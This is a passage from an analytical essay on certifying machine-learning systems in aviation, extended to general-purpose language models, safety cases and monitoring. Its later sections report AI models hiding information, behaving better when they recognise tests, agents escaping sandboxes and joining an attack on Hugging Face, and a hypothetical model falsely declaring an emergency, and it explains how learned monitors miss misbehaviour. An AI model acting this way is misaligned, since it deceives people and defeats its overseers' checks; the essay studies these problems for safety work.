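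The draft standard is also limited to systems that need development assurance level C or lower. Applicants must still work out what each failure would do to the aircraft to determine that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't lower the required level when the network is only a small part of a larger system, and that the committee could not agree on any guidance for levels A and B.

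A narrow task and a known environment are not enough to get a learned system approved for the most critical jobs. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that identifies which light-emitting diode someone has connected to an aircraft computer. The system applies a range of currents and measures the voltages, and a neural network recognizes the resulting curve, which differs by color. The task is very narrow, and the team measured the curves in a laboratory. The network would fit under the draft's ceiling for cabin lighting, which needs level D, but would be excluded for emergency lighting, which needs level A.

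Level C is also about the highest level that testing on a hundred rigs can support, according to the earlier calculation. The committee, however, says it set its ceiling to guard against "novelty uncertainties".

Below the ceiling, the draft tries to contain the unfamiliar part by grouping one or more models with the data processing they need into a machine learning constituent. For a camera system, the constituent might include the program that crops the picture, the network that finds the runway and the program that converts the network's output into a distance. Engineers assure the constituent as one unit and apply the existing standards to the rest of the aircraft.

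The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. The first SAE ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments. That June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on safety-critical open-source software, put publication at the end of the year. In October, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE also plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, so the restriction on reinforcement learning appears to stand. The committee warned in 2025 that ballots could change the contents, so the level C ceiling could change until the text is final.

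Engineers expect regulators to accept the finished standard as a means of compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes computer hardware for running neural networks. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned the draft emphasizes the development process over the finished model. The FAA would rather have applicants measure properties of the model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small input changes. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, an applicant might have to show how far its advice differs from the best altitude, and how much the advice changes when the measured wind changes by one knot.

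The FAA has also supported a more flexible method, Overarching Properties, which lets applicants propose their own kind of evidence. The applicant has to show that the intended behavior is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last property is particularly hard to show for neural networks. A reviewer can find and remove a forgotten branch in ordinary code, but unwanted behavior in a network has no separate location. Luettig and colleagues applied both this method and EASA's guidance to their lighting system, and found that Overarching Properties exposed several ways the argument for the network could fail.

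### EASA's levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems mainly by how much authority they have, then adjusts the required evidence to the harm a failure could do. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of civil aviation directors in September. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, gives their subdivisions.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
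|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's goal | Can override at any time |
| 2B | Works as a teammate toward a shared goal | Can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
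| 3B | Decides and acts | Is not involved |

An ordinary autopilot isn't AI in this scheme, but one that used machine learning to hold an altitude would probably belong in Level 2A. A machine-learning version of Garmin's Autoland would probably belong in Level 3, since the pilot may be unconscious.

An AI system can have a lot of authority but little potential to cause harm, or the reverse. A Level 3 drone that photographs an empty field may need little assurance because a crash would hurt nobody. A Level 1 display might need much more if a false picture could lead a pilot toward a mountain. Applicants therefore need both an AI level and a development assurance level.

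EASA also told the directors that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover from errors. On the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed such a role for pilots without properly checking whether they could perform it.

For Level 3, the blog post describes a proposal to let an independent system take over some of the monitoring from a person. Like the monitor in run-time assurance, this system would need a way to measure whether the AI's action is safe.

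### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's replacement for code-by-code traceability is learning assurance. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), EASA wanted assurance to focus more on the learning process and on whether the data were correct and representative. EASA said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform well enough on data it had never seen. It aimed to open the "AI black box" as much as practicable, but conceded in its 2021 draft guidance that applicants might not be able to open the box far enough and might then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

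Aerospace engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. For a runway detector the process would go roughly like this:

1. The applicant writes requirements for the detector, such as how often it must find the runway, and declares the conditions in which it will work.
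2. The applicant collects and labels pictures, checks that they cover those conditions, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. Developers train the network.
4. They test it on pictures that played no part in training, which completes the V for learning.
5. Engineers convert the frozen network into software or hardware for the airplane, under the conventional standards.
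6. They check that the converted network, once installed in the larger system, performs as the trained one did. This completes the V for implementation.

The last check is necessary because developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller ones in the airplane. Suppose the network reports a runway when its score is above 0.5, and the score on the training computer is 0.5004. If the airplane's computer stores the weights with fewer digits, the score could come out as 0.4997, and the network would not report the runway. A joint project by EASA and Daedalean in 2021 made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this move.

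The W-shaped development process gives reviewers a great deal to inspect. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants should document the whole route from raw data to the installed model, so that an investigator can tell which data and which training run produced it. If the detector misses runways at dusk, engineers might trace the failure to badly labeled dusk pictures. But the record shows how the weights were produced without explaining what they do, so a reviewer could approve every step and still not know how the network will respond to an unfamiliar picture.

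### The operational design domain

EASA asks applicants to declare an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the AI part. For a runway detector, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in clear weather. The ODD might require the sun to be at least 10 degrees above the horizon, the camera to be between 200 meters and 5 kilometers from the runway, and the descent path to be between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees.

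This is a new form of the known environment in the three-condition argument, but according to the blog post, EASA also treats the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace a particular weight to a requirement can still check whether the developer trained and tested the network across every part of the domain. The post is a second-hand account, but EASA's own conference paper is consistent with it. The paper describes the behavior of learned systems as hard to specify through a flow-down of requirements and asks for evidence within the "declared operational domain".

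Unlike traceability, the proxy doesn't help a reviewer find mistakes that no test has triggered. A reviewer can use the ODD to decide where to test, but its description of the domain wouldn't reveal that the network fails on a picture that falls between the tested ones.

In flight, the crew or a monitor also has to know whether the airplane is inside the domain. A computer can calculate the sun's height from the time and the airplane's position, but it may have no way to tell that a shower has just left the runway shiny. The pilots at Munich and Sydney had a similar problem because nothing in the cockpit showed whether anyone was protecting the radio beam.

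### Rules still in draft

EASA has put much of this into draft rules, which it published for public comment on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the draft as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and as a framework that it could later extend to further aviation domains. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in unlabeled data.

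EASA's draft rules are broader than the draft standard on this point, so an applicant with an unsupervised model could fall under the rules without an agreed industry standard for showing compliance.

Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the second notice as still to come. EASA had closed the comment period on the first notice in March but had not yet published its responses.

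EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. A concept paper isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Kinds of AI | AI levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | Supervised learning | Limited by harm, up to level C |
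| NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comment period over | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |

Symbolic AI reasons from facts and rules that people have written down. In its previous concept paper, from 2024, EASA observed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back toward this older kind of AI. A symbolic system may combine its rules in ways nobody foresaw, but people can at least read the rules.

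The blog post also states that Issue 03 leaves out artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job, because it "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The post describes today's large language models as within the paper's scope, but adds that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models such as these only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. This is probably because an airline supplier that buys a language model usually can't document how someone else chose the training data, so much of the evidence in the learning V is missing.

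### Approvals and trials

In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that airlines were using machine learning for flight planning, maintenance and inspections, but rarely to control the airplane.

The clearest step toward approval involves a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins gave the FAA a description of the function's network, its ODD, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper", a document for settling new questions in a project. The issue paper establishes how Collins can show that the network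 is acceptable, which is a separate step from approving a finished product.

Evans quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying "We started small." The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore its advice. Collins had a conventional algorithm for the same job but used a compact network because the algorithm needed more computation. Engineers could therefore compare the two on as many flights as they liked, much as the developers of the ACAS Xu networks could compare theirs with a table. A network that recognizes runways has no such algorithm or table to be compared with.

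Other projects have been close to approval or have supplied examples for future rules.

| System | Task | Documented status |
|---|---|---|
| Collins altitude network | Recommends a cruising altitude | FAA has approved the method of compliance |
| Daedalean traffic detector | Shows a pilot nearby aircraft and birds | Certification expected by early 2025 |
| Daedalean landing guidance | Finds the runway in camera pictures | Research flights with the FAA |
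| Boeing automatic taxiing | Moves the airplane on the ground | Example in EASA's 2024 guidance |
| Kairós FOR-DEC AI | Helps a crew compare options | Demonstration in 2026 |

The date for the traffic detector is a forecast from Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Neither forecast shows that an approval followed. The landing-guidance flights described in Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* were part of research into certification requirements. Engineers could collect evidence on them without having to show that the system was ready for ordinary pilots.

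The altitude network can't move the controls, and no approval documented so far gives a learned system the authority of even a simple autopilot.

### Confirmation or a first step

Supporters of the three-condition argument can take these limits as confirmation. Regulators still require a bounded task and a known environment. They relax the requirement for a readable design only at lower assurance levels, and they haven't agreed on any evidence that would replace it at levels A and B.

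The other interpretation is that regulators are being careful with something new. The joint committee describes its approach as incremental and cautious, and EASA expects to revisit its limits as methods improve. The Trident's gradual progress toward landing in thick fog is a good precedent for this approach.

According to the blog post, proposed Issue 03 contains two ideas that would help widen the limits as experience accumulates. The first is shadow operation, in which an AI system runs during real operations without controlling anything, so engineers can compare its output with what happened. The second is credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

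Suppose small airplanes collide once in a million flight hours, and a detector would prevent half of those collisions while causing one new accident in 100 million hours. It would prevent 50 accidents for each one it caused. Conventional certification counts only the accident the detector causes. EASA proposes to count the 50 it prevents as well, which could in principle lower a function from level B to level C, where the draft standard applies.

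Service experience could probably move the ceiling, but not all the way. Imagine 2,000 airplanes with the same frozen network, each flying 3,000 hours a year. Together they fly 6 million hours a year. If the network never fails, the operators can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the usual target for hazardous failures, after

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

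or five years. For catastrophic failures, with a target of 10⁻⁹, they would need 500 years. Experience on this scale could therefore support a move from level C to level B within the life of one product. It couldn't justify level A without some other kind of evidence, such as a mathematical verification of the network or a verified monitor around it.

Even the five-year figure is optimistic, because it assumes that someone notices every failure. A pilot who ignores a poor recommendation may never report it, though EASA's data-recording requirements would help catch such cases. The figure also assumes that the network's new job is like its old one. A traffic detector that only advises a pilot sees the encounters that result from the pilot's decisions. If the same detector began to steer, its own turns would create encounters that weren't in the record. Similarly, the ACAS Xu networks could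 give answers that were each reasonable and still steer into a collision.

Regulators probably do intend a cautious first step, and the drafts already extend to more learning methods and more authority, but not to more severe failures. Approvals at levels C and D can't settle the disagreement, because supporters of the strong reading object only to delegating dangerous authority. Approval of a level B function would be a much better test if its network were opaque and most of the evidence for it came from data and service history.

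## General-purpose AI measured against the three conditions

The learned systems that aviation authorities are considering mostly fail only one of the three conditions, while a general-purpose model may fail all of them. Three hypothetical systems, each with frozen weights and meant to help bring an airliner to Denver, show where a system goes from failing one condition to failing more.

The runway finder is a neural network that locates the runway in camera images. A conventional autopilot uses that location to steer. The landing policy is a single network that receives the airplane's speed, height and position and moves the controls itself, from ten miles out until touchdown. The Denver model is a large language model connected to the cockpit systems and the radio. Someone types "Get the passengers to Denver," and the model carries out the flight without further instructions.

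| System | Analyzable control law | Bounded task | Known environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway finder | The autopilot's law is analyzable, the network barely | Yes: report a position within a stated error | Mostly: light and weather have agreed ranges, but anything may appear in front of a camera |
| Landing policy | Barely, though verifiers might prove some properties | Yes: the usual touchdown limits apply | Mostly: the usual wind and terrain models apply |
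| Denver model | No | No | No |

Engineers know fairly well how to describe the surroundings of the first two. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes listing the parameters that define the domain, sorting the data a network can encounter in operation, and deriving requirements from the result. For the runway finder, the parameters would include the sun's height and the distance to the runway, and an engineer could tell whether a given picture was within the declared range. It is hard to say what the parameters would be for the Denver model.

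### A task without countable failures

An engineer can assess an automatic landing system by counting the touchdowns beyond 823 meters and dividing by the number of landings. There is no comparable event to count for the Denver model. If a thunderstorm closes the airport and the model lands at Colorado Springs, about 70 miles away, that might be a failure or a good decision. If a passenger has a heart attack over Nebraska, landing in Omaha disobeys the instruction but is clearly right.

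The airline could add limits, such as landing with at least 45 minutes of fuel and keeping 20 miles from any storm. The model could satisfy both and still get ahead of other traffic by falsely telling controllers that a passenger is dying. The airline could then prohibit false emergencies, but that rule would prevent only one more kind of failure. The touchdown limits work because an airplane can land badly in only a few ways, and regulators could list them all.

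Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a general argument of this kind. Safety engineers start with hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and estimate for each one

risk = probability of the hazard × severity of the harm

Both factors depend on what the system is for. A model that gets one number in 1,000 wrong is harmless in a pub quiz but could kill people if it calculates fuel. Khlaaf calls risk assessment of general models "intractable" until someone defines where they will operate, because they have too many possible applications. To fix this, she extends the operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. This description of a system's operating conditions would cover the application, the people involved, how data get in and out, the groups who might suffer discrimination and the assets at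 stake.

She supports this with a comparison to aviation, where regulators certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle that might do anything. She considers it unproductive to assume that somebody must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

Some AI developers hope to avoid the long list of uses by aligning the model, which means making its goals match human values. Khlaaf answers that alignment is a type of system requirement, and that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. MCAS, for example, pushed the plane's nose down exactly as its rules specified.

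The usual reply is that developers can bound each deployment even if they can't bound the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, in many types and degrees. An airline could use the Denver model only to turn a controller's spoken clearance into an altitude setting. That task has a start, an end and errors that engineers can count. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each intended use, so the two sides agree on the method.

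They may still disagree about whether a particular boundary actually limits the model. Telling the model to deal only with altitudes leaves all its other abilities in place, and a strange message might trigger them. An altitude selector that accepts only multiples of 100 feet from 2,000 to 41,000 leaves the model 391 possible outputs, whatever happens inside it. If the model can also speak freely on the radio, a 50-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can take 10¹⁵⁰ forms. EASA similarly proposes to allow off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on criticality.

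Bounding every deployment also takes a lot of testing. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a model makes an error less than once in 1,000 tries, a developer needs about 3,000 tries without an error. For 200 separate uses, that is 600,000 tries, and a new version of the model would need them again. Limiting the model to tested uses also gives up much of a general-purpose model's appeal, which is that people can use it for things nobody planned.

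### An environment that responds

An engineer can write the failure rate of any system as a sum over the situations it may meet:

failure rate = sum of [P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)]

For automatic landing, the first factor comes mostly from weather records. The wind at Denver is the same whichever autopilot is flying, so engineers can measure it once and use the figures to assess every new design. The Denver model would change the first factor as well as the second. If controllers noticed that it accepted every route change, they might reroute its flights more often than others, and the old rerouting records would no longer apply.

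An opponent can make a rare failure happen often. Suppose a model dangerously misunderstands one radio message in 10 million. If messages arrive at random, the probability of a dangerous error is 10⁻⁷ per message. Someone who finds that message and wants to cause an accident can send it every time, which raises the probability to nearly 1. A wind model doesn't have to account for an opponent, but a model of radio navigation signals does, because people sometimes jam or fake them.

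Software adds to the number of situations. A model with access to 20 programs, such as email, a browser and a booking system, can use five different ones in

20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480

different orders, and each step changes what the next program contains.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The test's designers had assumed that each agent would work alone and without access to outside computers, but the agents' own actions made both assumptions false. The assigned task was also bounded, but a limit on the task gives little protection if the system can act outside it.

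Aviation already has some ways of making people more predictable. Pilots and controllers use standard phrases and repeat instructions back to each other, so most of what a language model would receive over the radio would be close to a script. People are least likely to keep to the script in emergencies, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

An operating domain is difficult to describe even when nobody is attacking the system. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that such descriptions rest on human understanding of how conditions vary. A person would think to list fog, glare and snow for the runway finder, but a network might also be sensitive to how the camera compresses its pictures, which no pilot would notice. A language model could be sensitive to differences in wording that a person would likewise overlook.

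### What interpretability can derive

Khlaaf observes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model has learned by examining its internals. Their results have improved a lot, but they differ in kind from a stability margin.

One of the most detailed examples is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model and mapped which internal features influenced which others. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active and led to features connected with Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence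 that the Texas features were a real step in the model's calculation.

They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each map explains the answer to only one prompt, whereas the calculation for the bank-angle hold covers every gust in a class. Showing that the Denver model never declares a false emergency would require a result that covers every conversation it might have. If the model chooses from 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs only 100 fragments long. The verifiers that handle ACAS Xu's networks can't search a space like that. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from complete reverse engineering, toward methods it could judge by their usefulness on practical problems.

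Detectors are one such method. A developer collects examples of a model's internal activity during good and bad behavior and trains a small program to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity each time the model produces a word fragment. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system needs about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

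The later stages are necessary because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of those but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions. Among a billion actions, it catches 990 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Without later stages to filter the alarms, people would soon want to switch the detector off.

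This resembles run-time assurance, but the monitor is weaker. It learns from examples instead of applying a verified rule, so it may miss kinds of misbehavior that the examples didn't include. It is also slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That is reasonable for a training run, which a company can stop and restart, but it would be useless for an aircraft 50 feet above a runway.

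### Behaving the same in tests and in service

Autopilots also behave in service as they did in tests, a condition that the three-condition argument doesn't mention. Neither of the bank-angle hold's two inputs depends on whether an examiner is aboard, so its test results also apply to ordinary flights in the same conditions.

Software doesn't automatically behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test, partly from how little the steering wheel moved, and to run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. But somebody had to write that rule, and an investigator could find it in the code. People also behave differently in tests. Saab found that its test pilots flew more gently in the simulator than in the real Gripen.

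A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes many tests and descriptions of tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people were more accurate when the transcript showed an agent using tools.

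Recognizing a test affects how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. After training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

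All of these models are old now, and newer ones are probably better at detecting a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo found no flagrant misbehavior in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

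A simple calculation shows what this does to the statistics. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 test cases without misbehaving. If the tests represent ordinary use, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves in less than

3 / 10,000 = 0.03 percent

of cases. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the cases as tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 1,000 cases are informative, and the limit rises to 0.3 percent. The true position may be worse, because a convincing opportunity to do something terrible is difficult to fake. The cases that matter most could be the ones the model recognizes most easily.

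Researchers can take test cases from records of real use, which makes them harder for a model to recognize as tests. They can also suppress the internal features that become active when a model recognizes a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehavior increased in some settings. Suppressing these features is probably one of the more useful things interpretability can do for certification, since it helps establish whether a test result can be trusted. But it depends on having found all the relevant features.

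Developers have begun to treat the problem as something to control during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks developers in its September 2026 guidelines to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that would block a model from going further. It also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. If training penalized a model for writing "this looks like a test," the model might stop writing that but still behave differently when tested.

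### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to rebuild the missing conditions mathematically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out one such approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

1. A world model describes in mathematics how the AI system affects its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

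The world model is meant to restore the known environment, the specification sets limits like those of a bounded task, and the verifier replaces the analysis of a control law. Most of these parts already exist for the landing policy, because EASA's wind and radio-beam models could form the world model and its touchdown limits the specification. The proof would still be difficult, but it would be clear what had to be proved.

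For the Denver model, the world model would have to include controllers, passengers and other airlines. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this can't work for the dangers people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately, and in his view nobody can describe people or societies accurately enough. The Munich landing shows how much even a good model may leave out, and it involved radio beams, which are far simpler than people.

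Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. One aim of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), the plan for a British government program on the subject, is to handle uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. For example, engineers might prove that the airplane never descends below a safe altitude whatever the air traffic controller says, without having to predict what the controller will say. But the more the model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. If controllers could say anything, they could refuse every landing clearance, so nobody can prove that the airplane reaches Denver.

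The specification is a second weak point. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but somebody still has to define harm. She expects that as computers take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs some reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

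The program has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs of such guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who directed the program at the time, explained that he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for it because general models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

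By May 2026, ARIA had moved the £18 million intended for that work into mathematical tools. Ammann, who now directs the program, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The program is due to end in late 2027. It takes proposals in quarterly cycles, but ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way, according to the program's funding page (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

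Ammann also writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She prefers a learned certificate such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps shrinking as a system settles into a stable state. Checking a certificate takes a computer much less computation than finding one. Such certificates exist for small drones, but nobody has a suitable one for a language model, partly because nobody knows which quantity should shrink.

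The new direction suggests that a language model could help design an autopilot without ever being aboard the aircraft. The model would write the autopilot's control law and a proof of its stability margins. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would compare the equations with flight data. The finished autopilot would have an analyzable control law, regardless of the properties of the model that wrote it. Dalrymple argues that, for software, a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests because it must hold in all cases. This approach works for tasks that an ordinary program can do. It doesn't help with talking to air traffic controllers or deciding where to take a sick passenger, which are the reasons for wanting a language model in the cockpit.

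### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated surroundings. It is therefore an attempt to restore the bounded task and the known environment, at least on paper. It doesn't require an analyzable control law, because the developer may offer any evidence that supports the argument. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them.

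*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the safety case for advanced AI, with four kinds of argument a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted even though it is able to do harm, or other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. An inability argument would be easy to make for the altitude-setting version of the Denver model, which can't speak on the radio, but it gets harder as models become more capable. The argument from controls is similar to run-time assurance and needs a working monitor. The argument from trustworthiness depends heavily on how the model behaves in tests, so test recognition weakens it more than the others.

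Safety engineers have criticized how AI researchers use the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most of this work justifies a finished system by the results of tests before deployment. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are one step in a much longer safety argument.

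They also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In one published example, the claim is that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed at 50 hacking tasks. The missing argument would explain why failing at those 50 means it would fail at others. Linearity provides that argument for a simple autopilot, and a reviewer of ordinary software can get at least part of it by reading the code. For a language model, this argument is the hardest part of the case, so a format that lets a developer skip it is dangerous.

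Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety," in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence, starting before anyone builds the system, but they don't claim that this would make a network's behavior derivable.

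OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism because they cover development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unplanned behavior.

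The documentation has to cover training that discourages misbehavior, containment that limits what a model can reach, and live monitoring. The measures include repairing training exercises that a model could cheat on and having people attack the containment to find gaps. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how a training run is approved. After the training team writes its case, another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. There must also be a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

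A dissenting report is a sensible protection against safety that exists only on paper. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They also set no number equivalent to aviation's 10⁻⁹ or its touchdown limit. Two careful reviewers could read the same case and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, and the guidelines' only way to settle the disagreement is to let the more worried reviewer stop the run.

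### Aviation's habits without its mathematics

Many people who know both fields think the mathematics matters less than aviation's practices, and much of aviation's history supports them. Regulators approve flight software without a measured failure rate, license pilots whose behavior no control law describes, and, if Downer is right, get most of their confidence from service experience. Feakins and colleagues describe the methods they recommend as independent of any technology. On this view, AI developers could adopt aviation's practices now, without waiting for someone to understand neural networks.

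**Incident reporting.** Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and controllers in the United States. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The program doesn't depend on equations, and OpenAI's guidelines include several similar practices. The company would keep records of what its agents do in storage that nobody can alter, like a flight recorder, and run experiments to find the cause of serious misbehavior. It would also publish the findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

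Findings about an AI model are hard to turn into lasting corrections. After the Comet accidents, manufacturers could round the windows of every later airliner, but a correction to one model's weights may not carry over to the next model, which has different weights. Lessons about a model's surroundings last longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments in which it tests models, shouldn't be its only protection. That conclusion is just as useful for the next model, and OpenAI could reach it without interpreting any weights.

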